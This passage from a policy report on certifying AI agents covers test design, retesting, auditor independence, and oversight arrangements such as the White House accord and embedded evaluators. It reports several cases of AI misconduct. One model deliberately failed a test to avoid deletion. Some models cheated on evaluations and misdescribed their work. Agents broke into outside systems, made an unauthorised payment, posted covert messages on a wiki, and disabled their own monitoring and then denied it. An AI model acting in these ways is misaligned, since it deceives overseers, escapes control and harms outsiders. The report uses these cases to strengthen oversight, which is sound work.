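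A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort capability tests too. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing set.

An assessor can roughly allow for test awareness by counting only the conversations in which the system shows no sign of recognising the test. Suppose the refund agent tells all 400 test customers with faulty goods about their legal remedy, but shows signs of recognising the test in 43% of the conversations. Counting only the other 228 raises the 95% upper limit on the omission rate from about 0.75% to 1.3%, so the agent misses its 1% target. Even 1.3% is too low if the agent also recognised the test in some of those 228 conversations without showing it. Anthropic's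 *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Sometimes no adjustment can make test results reliable. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had shown many clear signs of recognising the scenarios, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). When a certification test has the same problem, the scheme should record the requirement as "not assessed".

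An assessor could give the refund agent the equivalent of a road test by sending trained customers through the shop's live chat without telling the supplier when. They would buy real kettles and report real faults. If they hear about their legal remedy less often than people in the formal test did, the assessor has found a difference that needs explaining. For a similar purpose, OpenAI ran Astra through a simulated deployment with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor. The refund limit doesn't need this kind of test, because the payment software enforces it.

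### Models tuned to the test

Test questions often end up online and then in a model's training data. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI checked for this by writing more than 1,000 new school arithmetic problems that closely matched GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

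A safety score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with a single score for each model's general capability. On many of those benchmarks, the more capable models did better. A supplier could therefore report progress on safety every time it bought a more capable model. That is fine for some requirements, since an agent that knows more consumer law will make fewer mistakes about it. It is more worrying if the requirement concerns what the agent chooses to do with its abilities, such as whether it cheats.

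Newer benchmarks measure such choices more directly, but developers can tune models to those too. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI wrote a test of whether a model exceeds its authority when facing a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but the people who built Astra knew about the incident and wrote the test themselves, so the result is weaker evidence about whether Astra would exceed its authority in situations they hadn't thought of.

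The results for Fable 5.2 are a reason not to trust such improvements too quickly. On peralice's benchmark of tempting tasks, it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model. It cheated on almost none of the tasks, and peralice at first took some of the few cases for grader mistakes, but a closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. Much of its apparent improvement seems to have been limited to tasks it could recognise as traps.

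Models can also pass by exploiting flaws in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Assessors should therefore read a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

The best way to check whether a supplier has tuned its system to the test is to keep some scenarios secret. The scheme can publish others so that suppliers know what it expects. If the refund agent omits the legal remedy in 2 of 400 conversations using published scenarios and in 20 of 400 using secret ones, the supplier has probably tuned it to the published ones.

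The scenarios are hard to keep secret because the supplier's own logs record them as soon as an assessor uses them. Each round therefore needs new scenarios. A completely new set would make it hard to compare this year's result with last year's, so the scheme could reuse a third of the old ones. If scores rise only on the reused scenarios, the agent has probably not improved much.

### Configurations that nobody tested

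Even a sound test of a model may reveal little about the product built on it, because the product's instructions, tools, settings and safeguards also affect how it behaves.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's level of alignment would be similar. That inference is reasonable for the shared model, but Fable 5's safeguards sometimes passed a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

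If the refund agent worked this way, about 32 of the 400 test conversations about faulty goods would go to the older model. Even if none of the 32 contained an omission, they would only support an upper limit of about 9% on that model's omission rate. A certificate should therefore name every model that can answer a customer and give the results for each.

Developers sometimes deliberately test a system without the safeguards that customers will have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model's behaviour as an agent without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Such tests show what would happen if the safeguards failed, but not how often the safeguards block legitimate requests, which a shop would also want to know.

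Checking the configuration is mostly clerical. The certificate can list the model version, tools and settings, along with a hash of the instructions, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single word. A program can compare the live agent with this list every night. If the shop reaches the model through another company's service, it has to trust that company not to change the model without changing its version name.

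### Changes after the certificate

An AI system can change very soon after an assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June 2026. The changelog in a copy of the card (Anthropic, 2026) shows that by 11 June the company had changed how one set of safeguards behaved and rewritten their description throughout the document. An assessor who had tested those safeguards on 9 June would have had to test them again the same week. By mid-November, Anthropic had also released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

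An unchanged agent can also become unsafe when laws change or fraudsters learn new ways to exploit it. For example, if a country extends its legal remedy for faulty goods from two years to three, an agent that had been giving correct answers may start misleading customers.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. The system then needs a new assessment even if it stays with the same customer. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and recorded in the technical documentation don't count.

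If the provider of software that ranks job applicants planned a monthly update to add new job titles and described the update's limits in the documentation, no new assessment would be needed. Replacing the model with one that ranks older applicants lower would be a substantial modification if the provider had not planned it, because the change affects compliance. Using the software to choose which employees to make redundant would also be a substantial modification, because that is a new purpose. An employer that makes a substantial modification takes on the legal duties of a provider.

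Somebody has to test a new version to know whether it still complies. If a notified body issued the certificate, the provider must report changes that could affect compliance to that body, which assesses them. Under internal control, which covers most recruitment software, the provider alone decides whether the new version complies. It can also describe its planned changes so broadly that hardly any later change requires a new assessment. A buyer should ask for the list of planned changes and for the test results on the version now in use.

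### How often to retest

The refund agent isn't a high-risk system, so a voluntary scheme has to choose its own testing schedule. Suppose the supplier updates the agent at the start of every month, each update is equally likely to introduce a fault, and the full test always finds it. Participants and specialists for one full test cost £19,200 under the plan above.

| Schedule | Versions tested each year | Average time before a test finds a new fault | Yearly cost |
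|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1 of 12 | 5.5 months | £19,200 |
| Every quarter | 4 of 12 | 1 month | £76,800 |
| Before every update | 12 of 12 | None in use | £230,400 |

An annual test of this product is nearly useless for eleven months of the year, unless the monthly updates are trivial. Quarterly testing, as in AIUC-1, is much better but still leaves two of every three versions untested. Testing before every update protects best, but it costs twelve times as much as an annual test and might lead a supplier to delay repairs.

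A cheaper arrangement is to decide in advance, as Bisconti and Galisai recommend, which changes call for which tests:

| Change | Test before release |
|---|---|
| New greeting or layout | Automated checks and simulated conversations |
| New instructions about returns | The same, then conversations with people |
| New model | The full test |
| New tool, such as one for issuing vouchers | Review of the refund limit, then adversarial testing |
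| New country or new consumer law | New answer key, then conversations with people |

If the supplier also tested with people every quarter and used the specialists once a year, the regular cost would be £28,800, plus the cost of any tests needed after larger changes. The regular tests are still necessary because ten small changes can add up to a large one, and because fraudsters can find a new method when there has been no update to trigger a test.

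### Samples of real use

Conversations with real customers are the most direct evidence of how the agent behaves, and using them avoids the problem of making a test look real. An assessor could read 300 randomly chosen conversations about faulty goods each month. If the agent omitted the legal remedy in 15 of them, after omitting it in none of the 400 test conversations, the sample would reveal a problem but not its cause. The model may have recognised the test, the supplier may have tuned the model for the test, the configuration in use may differ from the one tested, or real customers may ask different questions.

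A random sample finds few failures when failures are rare, so developers also search where they expect to find more. OpenAI uses AI models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to check whether ChatGPT caused it. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's model specification.

Mood is therefore a useful clue, but a poor substitute for a random sample. If mood worsened in 10% of the shop's conversations, and those were twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would still make up only about 18% of the conversations with violations. A scheme should use random samples to estimate the failure rate and targeted searches to find examples worth fixing.

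Reading real conversations also raises privacy problems. OpenAI uses only conversations from people whose settings allow it, who may differ from other users. The shop could remove names and order numbers before an assessor sees the conversations, and tell customers that an outside assessor may read their messages.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents acted without authorisation on real computer systems. The best-documented incidents happened during the companies' own training, testing and internal work. These affected outsiders, though they did not involve a customer's finished product.

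From 24 May, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. SiliconANGLE reports that a wiki moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, in which a model does something its developer did not intend, largely as a research question.

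In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An AI grader marked some of the responses in that task as correct. Another model made an unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

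Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. Anthropic found the three cases after OpenAI's disclosure by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of old tests, but it later reported that its automated search had missed some. In August, staff collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator found a fourth incident, from January.

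A certificate for a finished product would not have covered any of these events, but a management-system certificate could have if its scope included training and testing and its requirements were specific enough.

| Incident | Requirement that might have caught or prevented it |
|---|---|
| Messages on the German wiki | Agents can post only to approved sites, and outsiders can report problems to a named contact |
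| Hugging Face breach | Someone investigates every security alert within a fixed time |
| Hospital data | People check a sample of the answers that the AI grader marked correct |
| Cryptocurrency payment | The developer monitors every test run and reviews flagged actions within days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Staff confirm that the test environment is offline before each test |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Staff reconcile the transcripts searched with a full list of test runs |

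These requirements are easy to write in hindsight, as with the Cruise accident. Vaguer requirements would probably not have helped. OpenAI would have met a requirement to have a monitoring tool, since its tool raised the alarm. Anthropic's test environment was supposed to be offline, so Anthropic might also have met a requirement for an isolation policy on paper.

Some of these checks don't depend on the model. Before a test, an ordinary program can try to contact an outside website from the agent's computer. If it succeeds, the environment isn't isolated, even if it is documented as isolated. The refund agent's assessor can use the same method to confirm that the agent can reach only the order system, the payment software and the chat window. Such a check wouldn't have prevented the case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions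 after testers had deliberately given it internet access. Those testers needed to limit what the model could do online and have someone watch it.

The incidents changed how the developers assessed and ran their models. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures. OpenAI cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use, according to OpenAI's safety overview for Astra. In a commentary on an OpenAI disclosure, the blogger thezvi welcomed such safeguards but objected that developers were responding to misalignment only where it caused practical problems for deployment. A certification scheme that adds one requirement after each incident has the same weakness, because the next incident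 may be of a different kind.

### Incident reports, suspension and withdrawal

OpenAI's disclosures are voluntary. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company notes that no industry-wide framework sets explicit standards for disclosing misalignment. A certification scheme can fill part of that gap by making such disclosure a condition of the certificate.

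The AI Act's reporting duty covers only "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems, such as a death, serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights law. Providers must usually report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, so a provider that learned in September of a serious incident in June could still report it on time. If only the reporting deadline matters, a provider that rarely looks for incidents has less to report.

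The scheme should therefore also measure how long incidents take to discover. For the refund agent, reportable incidents could include any breach of the refund limit, any access to a system outside the agreed list, and any valid claim a customer lost after following the agent's advice. The supplier would have five days to report each incident and would state when the incident began. Customers and shop staff also need a way to report incidents directly to the certification body, because they may notice a problem before the supplier discloses it. A moderator noticed the agents on the German wiki long before OpenAI said anything in public.

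Investigators also need the agent's logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers provide them on request, along with system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Anthropic could find its January incident in August because the transcripts still existed. The logs must also be kept where the agent can't alter them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while doing their tasks, and that one then denied it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has catalogued 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, according to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the agent both exceeded its task and acted deceptively. An investigator therefore can't rely on the agent's own account, although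 these incidents don't show how common such behaviour is, because they include only cases that somebody noticed and documented.

A certification scheme also needs rules for suspending, restricting or withdrawing certificates. The AI Act requires a notified body to do one of these if it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline. The refund agent's scheme could suspend the certificate as soon as a refund exceeds the limit, or when a sample of real conversations shows an omission rate above 1%. During the suspension, the shop's staff would handle complaints about faulty goods. The supplier would get the certificate back after repairing the fault and passing a test with new scenarios.

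If every report led to a suspension, suppliers would have a strong reason not to report. The scheme could let a supplier keep its certificate if it reports a fault promptly and switches off the affected function the same day. It would reserve withdrawal for suppliers that hide an incident or an important change, or refuse a retest. The certification body should publish suspensions and withdrawals in a register, and the shop's contract should require the supplier to tell the shop about them directly, because few shops will check a register every week.

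## Who assesses, who pays and what assessors may see

Rules for suspending a certificate work only if the assessor is willing to report a failure. In most certification schemes the supplier chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor who fails many products may lose business to one who fails fewer. The best evidence on how much this distorts results and how to correct it comes from factories in western India.

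### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and firms that filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

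Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether different incentives would make auditors' reports more accurate. They randomly moved about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new arrangement for two years.

| | Ordinary arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
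| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers measured again, unannounced, for 20% of readings |

In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. To compare the two arrangements, the researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of the ordinary plants.

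At the ordinary plants, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, often putting it just below the limit. The new arrangement reduced these false reports by 80%, or 23 percentage points. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. Honest reports put those plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

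Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the false reports came largely from the incentives rather than from a few dishonest firms. A certification scheme therefore can't rely on choosing reputable assessors.

The fees were a warning sign. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants paid 24,000 on average. Some people in the industry told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Buyers of AI certificates can also compare the fee with the cost of proper testing. The participants and specialists in the refund agent's test plan cost £19,200, so a certification body that charges £8,000 for everything can't be running that plan.

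Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because better-paid auditors could still take bribes without checks, and checks would achieve less if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

AI assessments are harder to check than pollution readings. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar results, but two assessors may disagree about the kettle conversation, and the agent may answer differently the next day. A second assessor can read the recorded conversations, so that changes in the agent's answers don't affect the check. But the recordings won't reveal that the first assessor tested the agent only with easy customers, so the second assessor should sometimes repeat the whole test.

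### The PIP breast implants

An honest assessor can miss a dangerous product if it examines only the company's procedures. The French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017). TÜV audited PIP's quality system. In 2010, the French authorities established that PIP had been making implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

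Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. By then PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using approved silicone.

When the German courts asked what the law required of TÜV, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices, but left it to national law whether those people could claim compensation.

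National courts have disagreed about whether certifiers are liable. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected such claims. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. People who rely on a certificate therefore can't assume they will recover their losses from the certifier.

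The duty to act on evidence offers little protection if the assessor never looks where evidence might be found. EU law has since become stricter and now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years, and to test samples of the devices.

The refund agent's supplier could do something similar to PIP by passing the test with an expensive AI model and then serving customers with a cheaper one. The supplier's procedures would look the same to an auditor, but the monthly invoices from the model's developer would show the change. A certification scheme should give assessors the right to see those invoices and to test the live agent without warning.

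### One company as author, tester, certifier and insurer

Under AIUC-1, the voluntary certificate for AI agents, one company holds several roles that other schemes separate. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Outside audit firms collect the remaining evidence and write the reports, but the supplier chooses the firm and AIUC accredits it. For ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, accreditation comes from bodies that don't own the standard.

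Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certifies.

That reply is somewhat persuasive. A Gujarat auditor who filed a false report lost nothing if the plant went on polluting, whereas an insurer that certifies an AI agent may have to pay for refunds the agent wrongly issues. AIUC also runs the technical tests itself, so a supplier can't choose a lenient tester within the scheme.

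But the incentive applies only to losses that AIUC has insured and must pay itself. Insurers can limit their losses through exclusions, payment caps and higher premiums without making the product safer, and they often pass part of the risk to other insurers. The fees also arrive well before most of the losses, which matters to a young company that needs customers. A buyer could ask how much of each loss AIUC pays itself, and how many agents have failed its tests.

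Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to submit and with which tools. Even a fully independent assessor could test only the agent the supplier chose. Documents alone can satisfy some requirements that call for judgement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed the run of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up. Each company is to have:

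- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they stay within their authority;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes the accord as formalising industry self-regulation and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

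The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by 31 December 2026 they will form the internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they plan to put the internal controls in place. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

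The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls. An auditor hired in December may not know whether it will be checking that a monitoring system exists or that the system catches 95% of unauthorised actions. The first job could take a few days, while the second could need months of tests and a different kind of expert. The standards are internal, so a company could also write ones it already meets.

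Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord also leaves open who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A firm that helped design a developer's controls would have trouble judging them objectively. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, publish their methods and let outsiders check their work.

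Desai's company, Schellman, sells AI assessments, as the article discloses, and was the first firm AIUC accredited. Desai also calls for minimum qualifications for assessors, which would probably bring Schellman business and keep out some competitors. But readers can check the main criticism without trusting Desai, because the accord is only a page or two long and clearly lacks the definitions. The proposal for minimum qualifications deserves more caution, since qualifications that suit established audit firms could exclude small research groups that understand AI models better.

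### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that defining independence isn't enough either. The law, enforced since July 2023, lets employers use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The city's rules define independence fairly strictly. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. But the rules allow payment for the audit, so an employer or vendor can still choose its own auditor.

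The audit is narrow. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law requires ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, but not for age or disability, so a tool that ranks older applicants lower could still have excellent results. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

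Many employers can avoid the audit because the law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several needs no audit, even if they nearly always follow it.

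In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13. The missing reports don't prove the other employers broke the law, because some used no such tool and others may have decided the law didn't apply to theirs. An outsider can't tell these cases from violations, which makes the law hard to enforce.

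According to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. A second check had also given very different results in Gujarat, but in New York it was the regulator that had missed the problems.

### Illinois, licensed verifiers and industry standards

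Illinois has passed the first US state law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they manage serious risks, but do not require them to hire auditors.

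The value of the Illinois audits will depend on what the auditors examine. If they compare a developer only with its own safety framework, a developer that promises little will pass easily. Auditors who can test models, interview staff and read incident records could find problems that the framework doesn't mention. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that evaluations that measure what assessors intend are still very difficult to build. The two years before the first audits will therefore help only if someone uses them to develop methods.

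The federal government has made less progress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, includes a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. By the end of September, Duball was describing Congress as at an impasse.

Some proposals would have the government license private verification bodies. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose that the government decide what results it wants, require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, and withdraw the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve those results. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such regulators would oversee. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, originally proposed a voluntary version in which the state's attorney general would designate private bodies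 to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits.

Licensed bodies could hire specialists at salaries that few governments pay, and update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. But Gujarat's auditors had licences too, and nearly three in ten of their audits were false. If developers can choose among licensed bodies, the bodies have a reason to compete on leniency. Legal protection for certified developers would strengthen that reason by making a certificate worth more. A licensing law would need to provide for assigning the bodies to developers or checking their work, preferably both.

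The industry could also write its own standards. Under the accord, the six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. The companies know more than anyone else about how their models fail, and they can share lessons from an incident within weeks. But they also share an interest in requirements that all of them can meet cheaply.

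FINRA, a private body, writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of those rules. An AI standards body could work similarly if an agency had the authority and staff to reject weak standards, but the accord gives no agency that authority.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside assessors usually see what the developer decides to show them. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a different arrangement with METR, the nonprofit evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to an Anthropic employee's.

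Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

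Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's report of 5 November on how fast Anthropic is improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

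METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers can't check the estimate and have to rely on METR's judgement. If Anthropic could also have removed the statement about redactions, readers wouldn't have known that much of the evidence was missing, and the report would have looked better supported than it was.

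SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would disqualify METR from much of this work.

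Gyges wrote this in September, before the six evaluators' arrangement began. METR has since been willing to publicise the redactions, which counts somewhat against the charge that it is too close. The points about staff and authority still look right. The November report took only about half a person-year of work. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings. Anthropic could end METR's access, though it would lose some public trust.

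Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consultancy. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Accenture has also had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude, so it earns money from the success of a product it evaluates. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An outsider would need to know how much Accenture earns from the partnership to judge whether it meets the second condition.

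OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay can make a finding come too late to help a buyer. If an evaluator finds in March that a model ignores spending limits but publishes in June, a shop that installed the model in April will have been exposed to that risk for two months.

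Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which probably helps it compare them, but a mistake in its methods could affect the assessment of both companies. The overlap also suggests that few organisations can do this work.

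### Comparing the designs

An assessor has to be free of pressure, able to do the work, allowed to see the evidence and free to report it. The arrangements differ widely on these points:

| Arrangement | Independence | Competence | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new audits | Random assignment, pay from a central pool | Certified teams, with checks by other engineers | Measurements at the plant | Reports go to the plant and the regulator |
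| PIP's notified body | PIP chose it | A national authority designated it | Quality system, with no general duty to examine implants | No public report |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC tests, certifies and insures | AIUC accredits the auditors | The agent that the supplier submits | Buyers must ask the supplier for results |
| White House accord | Required but undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Reports go to a board committee |
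| Local Law 144 | Defined, but the auditor's client pays | No set qualifications | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | The employer must publish a summary |
| METR at Anthropic | No payment, but Anthropic can end access | Specialists in advanced AI | Similar to an employee's | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI agrees the terms | Specialists in advanced AI | Within an agreed scope | They publish; OpenAI can redact and request delays |

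Gujarat's arrangement gives assessors the most independence, and METR's at Anthropic gives them the most access. Combining the two would be difficult for the largest AI developers, because random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified assessors. A law could still help by giving evaluators a right of access for a fixed term and having someone other than the developer rule on disputed redactions.

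Random assignment is easier for customer-service agents, since many firms could learn to run the refund agent's test plan. Suppliers would pay a fixed fee into a pool, and the scheme owner would draw an assessor with no commercial ties to the supplier. A second assessor would reread 80 of the 400 conversations about faulty goods. If the first assessor had reported no omissions and the second found two in those 80, the omission rate would be around 2.5%, above the 1% limit. The scheme would then repeat the test and could stop using the first assessor. It could also repeat one in five full tests, chosen at random, which would add an average of £3,840 per certificate to pay participants and specialists.

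The scheme's contract should settle in advance what the supplier can remove from the report. The supplier has good reason to hide customers' names, and to hide the exact wording of a successful fraud until it has fixed the fault. It should not be able to remove the number of attempts, the number of failures or the assessor's overall conclusion. The report should mark and explain each redaction. If the supplier ends the assessor's access early, the certificate should lapse the same day.

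## Whether certified products and firms cause less harm

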